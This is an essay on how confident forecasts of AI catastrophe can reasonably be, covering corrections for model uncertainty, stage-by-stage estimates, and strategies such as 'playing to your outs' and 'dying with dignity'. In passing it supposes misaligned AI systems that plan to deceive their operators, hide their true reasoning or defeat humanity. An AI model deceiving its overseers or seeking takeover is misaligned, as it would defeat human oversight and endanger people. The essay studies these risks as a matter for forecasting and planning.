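Forecasters have no past human extinctions to test their predictions against, but they can still ask how likely their own reasoning is to be wrong. People who put p(doom) at 95 or 99 percent mostly reached that number through an argument that companies will build superintelligence, nobody will know how to align it, and humans will lose the conflict that follows. If the argument contains a serious mistake, the estimate has to change too. The chance of such a mistake is called model uncertainty, and a simple formula can account for it.

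### The correction for model uncertainty

The formula comes from work on risks that looked reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined physicists' calculations that particle colliders would almost certainly not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The overall probability has a second part:

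P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

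Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far more than the risk of two in a billion a year that the analysis estimated. The analysis did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. Two researchers corrected it and estimated an even lower risk, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

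An argument can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The case for AI doom contains little arithmetic, so if it is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong as Kelvin was, through a mistaken idea about how AI systems come to have goals.

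The blogger Scott Alexander applies the same reasoning to ordinary beliefs in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a computer model gives an incumbent politician 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election. Programmers make disastrous mistakes more often than once in a billion times, so a sensible reader would be much less confident than that. Without the model, the reader would have said about 50 percent, so any weakness in the model should move them back towards that figure, even though the true chance could in principle be higher than the model's estimate.

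Alexander's other example is a creationist who calculated odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 against a living cell forming by chance. The arithmetic may well have been right, but the creationist forgot to allow for the possibility that cells arose in a way the calculation did not cover.

### From 99 percent to 91.1

The correction works the same way at the top of the scale, as Ord and colleagues note, except that there it lowers the estimate. Take someone with an argument that makes doom 99 percent likely if it is sound. They think there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed, and in that case they would put doom at 20 percent. Their overall estimate should be

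(0.90 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.911

or 91.1 percent. Their chance of survival rises from 1 percent to 8.9 percent. Of those 8.9 points, 8 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and only 0.9 from the possibility that it is right and humanity is lucky.

A higher probability from the argument hardly changes this. If the argument made doom 99.999999 percent likely, the highest figure quoted for Yampolskiy, the same doubts would lower the overall estimate to 92 percent. With a fallback of 20 percent, someone could keep an overall estimate of about 99.999999 percent only if they put the chance of a flaw in the argument at about 1 in 80 million.

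The fallback estimate is the probability of doom if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest number in the formula to set, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the corrected estimate for an argument that, if sound, makes doom 99 percent likely.

| Fallback estimate | 1% chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw | 30% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
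| 20% | 98.2% | 91.1% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 84.3% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.8% |

The fallback is an average over all the ways the argument could fail. If it fails because alignment turns out to be easy, doom might be only 5 percent likely. If it fails because AI improves more slowly than expected, doom might still be 80 percent likely. Someone who thinks 40 percent of the possible flaws are the first kind and 60 percent are the second should use a fallback of 50 percent.

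Some people's estimates already allow for the possibility that their argument is wrong. In 2022 Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. He left the rest for the possibilities that he might be wrong about how competent humanity would become or that his whole model might be badly off, and for a "teeny" chance that everything would go right. Correcting his figure again would count the same doubt twice. The correction applies to people who give the probability their argument implies as their p(doom), without allowing for the argument being wrong.

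### Many routes, a small target and no second try

A conclusion can hold even if one argument for it is wrong, provided a second argument supports it without resting on the same assumptions. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. In case they were wrong about that, they also argued that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. There would be reason to worry only if both arguments failed.

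MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar case for doom. It lists several advantages that AI could have over human scientists, including speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them would be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly. Showing that one advantage is exaggerated therefore does little to weaken the argument.

Having several arguments for doom helps less when they share an assumption that could be wrong. Suppose there are three independent arguments, each of which would make doom 99 percent likely and has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. The chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 percent, so if doom would still be 20 percent likely in that case, the corrected estimate is 98.9 percent. Now suppose that all three assume nobody will solve alignment in time, and that there is a 5 percent chance somebody will. The estimate drops to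 95 percent, and adding more arguments with the same assumption would barely raise it. MIRI's list of advantages supports the claim that AI will surpass humans, but the AI's goals are a separate question. Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

Another reason for near-certainty is that perhaps few of the goals an AI system could have require living humans. If so, people should expect doom before they hear any detailed argument for it, just as they should expect a given player to lose a lottery with a billion players. Alexander agrees that a lottery forecast needs no correction for model uncertainty, because a hidden flaw in the lottery is as likely to hurt that player as to help him. If AI's goals were drawn from a similar lottery, the fallback estimate of doom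 would be close to 99 percent.

Developers train a system towards behaviour they want, test it and change what they dislike, so they aren't picking its goals at random. Kraus points out that no engineer did this for human evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their main comparison. Pessimists reply that training rewards good behaviour, which many different goals could produce, and that some of those goals would be deadly in a more powerful system. They may be right, but their reply is an argument about how training works and could be mistaken, so it can't justify a fallback that needs no argument.

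Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity will get no second try. According to Kraus, they compare aligning superintelligence to building space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than the operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent attacker looks for the one weakness the defenders missed. An engineer whose prototypes each have a 10 percent chance of working has about a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts, but only a 10 percent chance with a single attempt.

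The strength of this point depends on how sharp the line is between AI systems too weak to be very dangerous and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown it will be sharp. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, which gives them some of the practice that a space probe's designers lack. Pessimists answer that even gradual progress must eventually produce a first system able to defeat humanity, and that a method that worked on every earlier system could fail on that one. This is a good reason to think the danger is large, but it would support near-certainty only if methods tested on slightly weaker systems almost always failed on slightly stronger ones.

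### The rocketry reply

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky agreed that he would turn out to be wrong about many things, but he took little comfort from this because, in his view, mistakes about a hard problem usually make it harder. When people are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, he wrote, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared and in a way they didn't foresee, rather than going exactly where they wanted on half the expected fuel.

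The reply supports a high fallback estimate, but it gives no reason to think the argument is less likely to be flawed. Suppose nine out of ten possible flaws would make doom certain, and the tenth would leave it at 20 percent. The fallback estimate is then 92 percent. If the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the overall estimate is 98.3 percent, and the chance of survival still rises from 1 percent to 1.7 percent.

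Bad surprises can be much more common than good ones and still not cancel them out, because an estimate of 99 percent can rise by only one point but fall by 99. For the overall figure to stay at 99 percent in this example, only one flaw in 80 could be a good surprise. Yudkowsky's reply therefore makes the correction smaller, perhaps much smaller, but doesn't eliminate it.

The comparison with rockets also fits an alignment plan better than it fits the argument for doom. A rocket's design is a plan for success that depends on thousands of parts behaving as expected, so almost any error in it does harm, and alignment plans are probably similar. Yudkowsky wrote that even a scheme that seemed to him sure to work might have about a 50 percent chance in practice. The argument for doom, however, is like a prediction that the rocket will explode. If an engineer predicts an explosion because she misread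 a pressure gauge, her mistake doesn't make an explosion more likely.

Yudkowsky could answer that nobody needs a gauge to predict that a rocket will explode, because rockets explode unless everything goes right. This is the small-target argument again, and it depends on whether aligning an AI system leaves as little room for error as launching a rocket, which is one of the things he might be wrong about.

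### Multiplying the stages

Critics of near-certainty often divide the path to catastrophe into stages. In January 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and listed five things that could each prevent disaster. He estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had failed, as Cappelen and colleagues did with their survival stories.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Chance of doom remaining |
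|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

His result of 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI, and he thought other AI-related disasters were more likely, at perhaps 8 percent. He also observed that someone who gives each safeguard only a 10 percent chance of working would get 59 percent.

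Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also chained conditional probabilities and got a best estimate of about 1.6 percent. He stressed that the uncertainty at each stage was huge, and concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be under 3 percent. That conclusion is compatible with a much higher p(doom). If there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 2 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 50 percent, a person deciding what to do should use the weighted average, about 21 percent.

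Yudkowsky and Soares say that calculations like these are examples of the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call anything 99 percent likely, so a critic who divides a likely event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Suppose the true probability of an event is 90 percent. If someone divides it into 24 steps and gives each one a cautious-sounding 95 percent, the product is 29 percent. Each step would need a probability of about 99.6 percent for the product to be 90 percent.

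The stages may also be less necessary than they look, since a disaster can skip one of them. And people tend to forget how much they would have learned by the time they reached a late stage. If ordinary training had failed to align AI, alignment would be harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he should then be less hopeful about better methods than he is today. If he lowered his last three figures to 40, 30 and 10 percent, his 2.6 percent would become about 10 percent, which is a large increase but still far below 99 percent.

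Weak evidence suggests that a common outlook drives people's answers at different stages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for expecting an AI takeover into six stages, and reviewers of his report gave their own probabilities for each. Reviewers who gave one stage a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too, with 13 of the 15 correlations between stages being positive.

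Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, anyone who lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates each will end up with far too high a total. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 4 percent, the total is 40 percent, but someone who rates each at 8 percent gets 80 percent.

Lists of things that must go right for humanity to survive have the same weakness. Soares's 2022 list has about sixteen items, such as a leading company having enough time and its managers being able to recognise a fake solution. If the items were independent and each had a 75 percent chance of going right, humanity would have a 1 percent chance of survival. At 90 percent each, the chance would be about 19 percent. Soares did not multiply probabilities in this way. He accepted that the items were correlated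 through humanity's general competence, and that however many problems he listed, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he had misjudged that competence.

So multiplication alone can't settle the dispute. But the dispute does show that an overall figure can range from a few percent to almost 100 percent depending on how a person divides up the problem, which is a reason to give the fallback estimate more weight.

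### Forces treated as unlimited

Having many routes to doom makes an argument for it more secure only if the routes don't all depend on the same mistake. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has suggested a mistake that many of them could share. She guesses that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong. If there is some pressure to build AI agents, they assume extremely capable agents will appear almost at once. If a pause can't last forever, they treat it as if it would last no time, and if a regulation would miss one dangerous project, they consider it worthless. She called this a weak guess, and possibly an unfair one.

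Her complaint matters most for questions of degree. A treaty that delays superintelligence by fifteen years is worth much more than one that delays it by fifteen days, though neither lasts forever. Someone who treats both as failures will rate every policy as useless and reach a 99 percent probability of catastrophe without estimating how much any policy would achieve.

Grace's objection matters less where a force only has to pass some threshold. A chess program doesn't need infinite skill to beat an amateur every time, and a superintelligence wouldn't need unlimited power to defeat humanity. To answer the objection, a pessimist would have to explain why a force is strong enough to pass the threshold, for example by estimating how long a company could resist commercial pressure and how long alignment research would take.

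### Is any number justified?

Everything so far assumes it makes sense to argue whether p(doom) is 91 or 99 percent. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They republished the essay in 2026, saying the estimates had become no more rigorous since.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to AI takeover. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and government. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

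They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence. A track record also can't show who is right about very small probabilities. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. By the same mathematics, it would take about as many to show that a forecaster who never went above 99 percent was worse.

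The critique also applies to the correction for model uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't estimate the chance that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. The 10 percent and 20 percent in the worked example are therefore guesses. Still, if the chance that an argument for 99 percent is flawed is between 5 and 30 percent, and the risk if it is flawed is between 20 and 80 percent, the overall estimate falls between 75 and 98 percent. Someone who finds those ranges reasonable can conclude that p(doom) should be below 99 percent without knowing its exact value.

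If no method supports a p(doom) of 99 percent, no method supports 0.38 or 0.01 percent either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave this possibility aside. They argue that governments would need high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, so people who offer high estimates carry the burden of proof. This principle concerns when a state may use its power and is not evidence that the risk is low. They also claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated should not be confident about that claim either. The reader agreed that good policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worth having if it is high.

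Governments can't wait for a better method, because letting AI companies carry on is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position to NASA's before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers warned that the shuttle might be unsafe. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing everyone on board. Decisions about risk often rest on disputed expert judgement like this. The comparison supports taking warnings about AI seriously without precise figures, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent or 99 percent.

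The critique also takes away the engineer's reason for refusing to campaign. If nobody can justify a figure of 99 percent, that figure is not a good reason to give up.

### A defensible 95 and a defensible 99

If we grant the pessimist that doom is certain if the argument is sound, the chance of survival is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of surviving if it is. That product can be at most 5 percent for an overall doom estimate of 95 percent, and at most 1 percent for an estimate of 99 percent. The table gives the largest chance of a flaw that a person can admit at each level.

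| Fallback estimate | To stay at 95% | To stay at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 95 percent can still accept a 10 percent chance that they have misunderstood the problem, and a 50 percent chance of survival if they have. That is a very confident view of a technology nobody has built, but it allows for an ordinary amount of error.

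Someone who puts doom at 99 percent and admits the same one in ten chance that their argument is flawed must also believe that doom would be 90 percent likely even if the argument failed. To support that belief, they need a second argument that doesn't share the assumptions of the first. If they have none and would otherwise put survival at even odds, they can admit only a 2 percent chance of a flaw. For biomedical papers, which report experiments that other scientists can repeat, the estimated share that deserve retraction goes up to 1 percent, and Ord and colleagues regard a retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws.

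Disagreement among informed people makes it harder to believe that the chance of error is only 2 percent. Yudkowsky and the superforecasters have each been more than 99 percent sure, in opposite directions. Even though their forecasts have different deadlines, at least one side has probably trusted its reasoning far too much, and neither can easily show that the other side made the mistake. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's figure premature but says it is also too early for sceptics to declare victory.

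An estimate of 99 percent is easier to defend when it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with present techniques. An overall p(doom) of 99 percent also requires near-certainty about what governments and researchers will do before then. A 2 percent chance of a lasting ban, with a 90 percent chance of survival under it, is enough to bring the overall figure below 99 percent.

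## Playing to your outs

Someone who has allowed for their own mistakes and still puts the chance of doom at 95 percent expects most sensible plans to fail. Players of card games such as Magic: The Gathering often face a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), from Magic's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, defines an out as a card or event that a losing player needs in order to win. The players' rule is that someone who is losing should identify her outs and then play as if one of them will come.

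### Two cards in forty

Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck and will draw one before her opponent can win. Two of the 40 are spells that each do 3 points of damage. If she attacks now with all her creatures, her opponent will have 3 points of life left, and either spell will win her the game. With any other card she loses, because she has nothing left to defend with. If she instead holds her creatures back as blockers, she will last several more turns, but her opponent will keep getting stronger. She would then win only if he blundered, about once in 100 games.

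Attacking wins 2 times in 40, or 5 percent of the time, and defending wins 1 percent of the time, so she should attack. She isn't being optimistic, since she expects to lose 19 games out of 20 and would be foolish to bet on herself at even odds. If defending won 10 percent of the time, the same comparison would lead her to defend. Playing to your outs means choosing the move with the best chance of winning, in a position where that move looks reckless because it usually loses sooner. Hearthstone's *Midgame Week*, a guide to another card game, warns players about the wide gap between winning and "not losing yet".

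The best-known example in Magic is a professional match that Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew Char, a spell that can damage either a creature or a player. The obvious move was to kill Ruel's best creature, which would have prolonged the game, but Jones would still have lost. He aimed the spell at Ruel instead, and on his next draw he found the card that did the last 3 points of damage. People remember the match because he drew that card, but his decision would have been just as good if he had drawn a different one.

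Wizards of the Coast goes further and argues that playing to your only out can't hurt you. If the card doesn't come, you lose however you played, and if it does, you are better off for having prepared. The argument is sound because nothing you do can change the order of the cards in your deck. It otherwise resembles the fatalist's argument for staying at the dinner table during an air raid.

### Dignity points

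Yudkowsky calls his version of the rule "dying with dignity", a much gloomier name. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects his uses of the phrase in conversations that MIRI began publishing in November 2021. In one, he says that he sees no way out through hard work alone, and that people can only hope for a miracle and prepare for it without knowing what it will be. He uses "miracle" to mean that his picture of the situation turns out to be wrong in some helpful way. He thought the best preparation was to face the expected disaster as competently as possible. In another, he ranks failures by how undignified they are. A company that trains its AI on the tests it should have kept for checking the AI's behaviour fails with little dignity. One that sees bad behaviour in the tests and carries on anyway has less, and one that never thought of testing has less still.

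On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that people find it hard to stay motivated by that. He proposed that they aim instead for dignity, which they can gain even if everyone dies. He measured it in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit, whether it raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from one third to one half.

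One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks. Yudkowsky thought this research might at best let somebody warn an AI company that its system could be planning to deceive its operators, and he expected the managers to ignore the warning. He still thought it more dignified to die after a warning than without one. He also thought that if he was wrong in a way that made the problem easier, a civilisation that had built tools for inspecting neural networks would be better able to take advantage of that.

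Yudkowsky rejected the calm acceptance of death that the name suggests. When an imaginary reader asks whether he means that, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because acceptance would not improve the log odds of survival. But he also told readers not to set their hearts on surviving. He said he was trying a little less hard than when he had put the chance of survival nearer 50 percent, where the logistic success curve is steeper.

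Maximizing dignity can conflict with maximizing the chance of survival, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Suppose one plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival, and another leaves it with 0.5 percent for certain. The first plan is better, since its average is 0.55 percent. But its average log odds are −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the second, so somebody who maximized average dignity would choose the second. That person might even avoid finding out how bad the situation is, because learning whether a 0.55 percent chance is really 0.1 or 1 percent would also lower the average log odds. The answer in the discussion was that dignity is a short-term guide. While the chance of survival is tiny, people should collect improvements that multiply together, but their ultimate goal is the highest probability of survival.

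### Ladish's objection to the name

Within days, Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposed a different name for the same strategy. Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and agreed that people should maximize the log odds of survival. But when he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, which he did not find inspiring. His friend Eli Rose had suggested the phrase from Magic. Ladish wrote that a good Magic player who is far behind doesn't fool herself about the odds but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

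Some readers thought the whole quarrel was over a joke, since Yudkowsky had published his post on April Fool's Day. At the end of the post, the imaginary reader asks about the date. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is a joke, or rather a preview of what he might need to say later, and then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. Ladish thought perhaps only the announcement in MIRI's name was a joke, because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all the rest on other days. The collected conversations support Ladish, because Yudkowsky uses the phrase seriously in them months earlier, though log odds don't come up.

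The two names could still have different effects on the people who use them. One commenter wrote that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up, and that they would not fight as hard for it. Another said that Yudkowsky's post had finally convinced them to work on alignment by showing them that the experts had no plan. Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought that hopeful people may lose sight of reality and resigned people may lose the will to work. He advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever helped. These are all anecdotes, mostly from people reacting to a post they had just read. Ladish was very confident only that the dignity framing was bad for him.

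A better argument for dignity appeared in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. When two plans both seem to have no chance of working, people can't tell which lowers the risk more, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified, and could use that as a guide to the risk. The danger is that their sense of dignity may respond to something else, such as whether a plan looks respectable. Another alignment researcher made this point with a story about a mother starving behind a locked vault door. A son who looks for a dignified attempt may settle for one he could defend afterwards, while a son who wants her out will keep looking for a way to open the door, even if he knows he will probably fail.

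*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* advises people, without using a slogan, to let themselves feel the bad news and then keep maximizing expected value in the normal way.

### Outs that nobody has seen

A Magic player knows every card in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive superintelligence. One commenter called this the largest drawback of Ladish's framing. People who play to the outs they can think of will feel that they are playing to all of them, and may ruin other outs without noticing.

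The player with 40 cards can make this mistake too. Suppose she has overlooked that defending would make the game last long enough for several combinations of cards to turn it around. Together these give her another 8 percent chance of winning, which she loses if she attacks.

| | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning that she sees | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of winning that she has overlooked | 0% | 8% |
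| Actual chance of winning | 5% | 9% |

She applied the rule correctly to what she knew and still chose the worse move. She can guard against this by estimating how likely she is to have overlooked something, even if she doesn't know what it is. If the extra 8 percent exists with probability q, defending wins 1 + 8q percent of the time, which is more than 5 percent whenever q is above one half. A player who has seen thousands of similar positions might put q at 5 percent and attack, but a beginner should hesitate to do the same.

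People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe are more like the beginner. Some campaigners might believe that a ban within two years is the only way to survive, and win support for it by announcing that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If the ban fails and 2030 passes without a catastrophe, governments may stop listening to warnings about AI. The campaigners would then have lost the chance of a treaty in 2032, which they had ignored because they expected everyone to be dead by then.

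The player may also be wrong that she is losing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that she has misread the board and that careful defence would really win half the time. Defending then wins 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent of the time, which beats the 5 percent she gets from attacking. One commenter made the general point that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will be less devastating than you expect, you should usually just play well.

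This matters a great deal for anyone whose remaining hope comes mainly from doubt about their own argument, such as the person whose doubts lowered their estimate from 99 percent to 91.1 percent. In most of the cases where that person expects humanity to survive, the situation was never as desperate as they thought, and ordinary competent work on alignment and regulation is what helps. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* takes the possibility that luck will be enough as the natural starting point, and puts the burden of argument on those who think otherwise. A reader who agrees with him has no reason to treat humanity as almost sure to lose.

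Ladish anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that the real world is far more complex than a Magic game, and that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, whether they are new alignment strategies, talented researchers or policies that would allow more time. In the comments he admitted that he did not know of any outs, only of some things an out might require. A critic answered that if the advice is to learn more about the game, people should say so without the metaphor. Ladish's best defence was that in most futures where humanity survives, somebody probably did find a way and commit to it. At some point the search has to end, and people who never commit to anything may fail to use an out they have correctly identified.

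Wizards of the Coast advises players who can't see their outs clearly to make the game more complicated. A player with two creatures facing four is losing, as is a player with none facing two, but with more creatures in play her opponent has more chances to make a mistake, and more of the cards in her own deck could help. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep options open, for instance by having rules for verifying a treaty ready before any government wants one. The comparison shouldn't be taken further, because a more chaotic race between AI companies would also give everyone more chances to make a fatal mistake.

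### Many players with one hand

In a card game, one person decides how to play the hand, but thousands of people work on AI risk, and they disagree about the best route to survival. One commenter expected that 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes.

Suppose three groups each pursue a different route, and each route has a 5 percent chance of working. If the routes don't interfere with one another, the chance that at least one works is about 14 percent, much better than if everyone had chosen the same one. But if each group's work halves the chances of each of the other two, every route drops to 1.25 percent and the total to under 4 percent. Humanity would be better off if two of the groups had done nothing, leaving the third with its 5 percent chance. Groups could easily interfere in this way. For example, one might try to negotiate a treaty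 between the United States and China while another tries to persuade the American government to build superintelligence before China does.

The opposite problem arises when everyone correctly identifies the most promising option and chooses it. *FAQ*, an August 2026 essay in favour of human intelligence amplification, argues that people choose the most promising field without checking how many others have already chosen it. It compares being the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation and the 3rd on amplification. The essay proposes engineering the genes of future children so that some grow up intelligent enough to solve alignment or find another way to avoid catastrophe. The obvious objection is that the children will grow up too late to help.

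The essay answers with a calculation about AGI, by which it means AI that would probably take over the world soon after somebody created it. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and that amplified humans could end the danger in year 50. If extra work brings that date forward to year 40, the chance of reaching safety rises by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.052

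or about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, AGI will more likely than not arrive within seven years, and the same work still adds about 1 point.

The result is very sensitive to the yearly chance of AGI. At 25 percent, which makes AGI more likely than not within three years, the gain shrinks to about one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the amplified humans would succeed, and the essay leaves out ways they could make AI more dangerous. The essay also supports a pause, and its case is stronger if governments agree to one first. A pause is wasted unless somebody uses it to work on a lasting solution, and finding that solution a year sooner then helps as much as extending the pause by a year.

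### Assuming whatever would make the plan work

Yudkowsky's post warns about a habit that can look very much like playing to your outs. A researcher might have an alignment method that works only if AI companies give outsiders full access to their systems. That seems unlikely, but he reasons that humanity is doomed without such access, so he may as well assume the companies will provide it. Later he finds that his method also needs a two-year pause, AI systems that write down their true reasoning, and a test that catches every hidden plot, and he uses the same reasoning to assume each of these.

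If the four assumptions are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. The researcher is then planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were ever a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, and that people who reason this way don't usually keep count of how many times they have done it.

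If "doomed anyway" is even slightly wrong, the researcher can't defend his approach by saying that 0.8 percent is better than nothing and that he is only doing what the card player did. Suppose humanity has a 2 percent chance of surviving by other means in the 99.2 percent of cases where at least one of his assumptions is false. He has stopped thinking about those cases, yet they contribute almost 2 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, more than twice what his method could contribute if it worked perfectly.

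People who reason this way also tend to forget that the assumption was unlikely. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes a test of this with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by trial and error. The organiser asked three junior alignment researchers to write out a complete solution before making a move, with a probability for each step. Each said that the level seemed impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When it turned out to be false, they chose another and again said about 70 percent, though one of them eventually came down to 60. They made nine such predictions in total, and all nine were wrong. If the predictions had been independent and calibrated, that would happen about twice in 100,000 times.

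The test was tiny, and puzzle designers deliberately make the natural guess wrong, so nobody should expect alignment researchers to be wrong nine times out of nine at work. A later group with more experienced and more pessimistic members did better, and one of them solved the level on the first attempt. But the puzzle was easier than real research in one way, because the players knew that the level had a solution. That made "it's impossible unless this is true" some evidence that the assumption was true. Alignment researchers don't know whether their problem has a solution that people can find in time.

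The error grows quickly when a plan has several such steps. Someone who rates four assumptions at 70 percent when each is only 30 percent likely will think the plan has a 24 percent chance of working, about thirty times the true figure.

Ladish agreed with the warning but thought people could take it too far. Any plan that saves humanity will probably need several unlikely things to go right, and somebody has to work on each of them. He therefore distinguished between comfortable improbabilities, which a person assumes because their own plan needs them, and things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. Suppose survival requires both a treaty and a reliable way to detect secret data centres. If each has a 10 percent chance, humanity's chance is 1 percent. An engineer who raises the chance of reliable detection to 20 percent doubles humanity's chance, even if she believes the treaty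 will probably never be signed. The researcher with four assumptions went wrong by believing them, or at least by planning as if he did.

In practice, few steps are strictly necessary. Humanity could survive without any way to detect secret data centres if alignment proved easy or superintelligence proved impossible to build. The engineer can only say that detection would help in many of the ways a ban could succeed. That claim is weaker than Ladish's wording requires, but other people can check it, and it still distinguishes the engineer from a researcher whose work helps only if four particular things all happen.

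### Preparing for a surprise or betting on one route

Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survives, it will be through some unforeseen piece of luck rather than because somebody bet everything on a clever scheme. He expected the survivors to be people who had faced the facts until that luck came along, and who then had the resources and good sense to use it. One commenter compared this to a programmer tidying the whole program because they don't know where the bugs are.

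General preparation can be better than specialising when many different lucky surprises are possible. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, and at most one will happen. A group that prepares thoroughly for one surprise has an 80 percent chance of turning it into survival if it happens, but no chance of using any of the others, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 percent. A group that trains researchers, builds trust with governments and keeps money in reserve might have only a 20 percent chance of using whichever surprise comes, but it can use any of the ten, so its overall chance is 2 percent.

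Suppose that one of the ten surprises has an 8 percent chance and the others still have 1 percent each. The specialists who prepared for that one succeed 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for the generalists. With these numbers, specialising is better once the likeliest surprise has more than a 3 percent chance. The card player with two winning cards in 40 was right to specialise because she knew which cards she needed and how likely she was to draw one.

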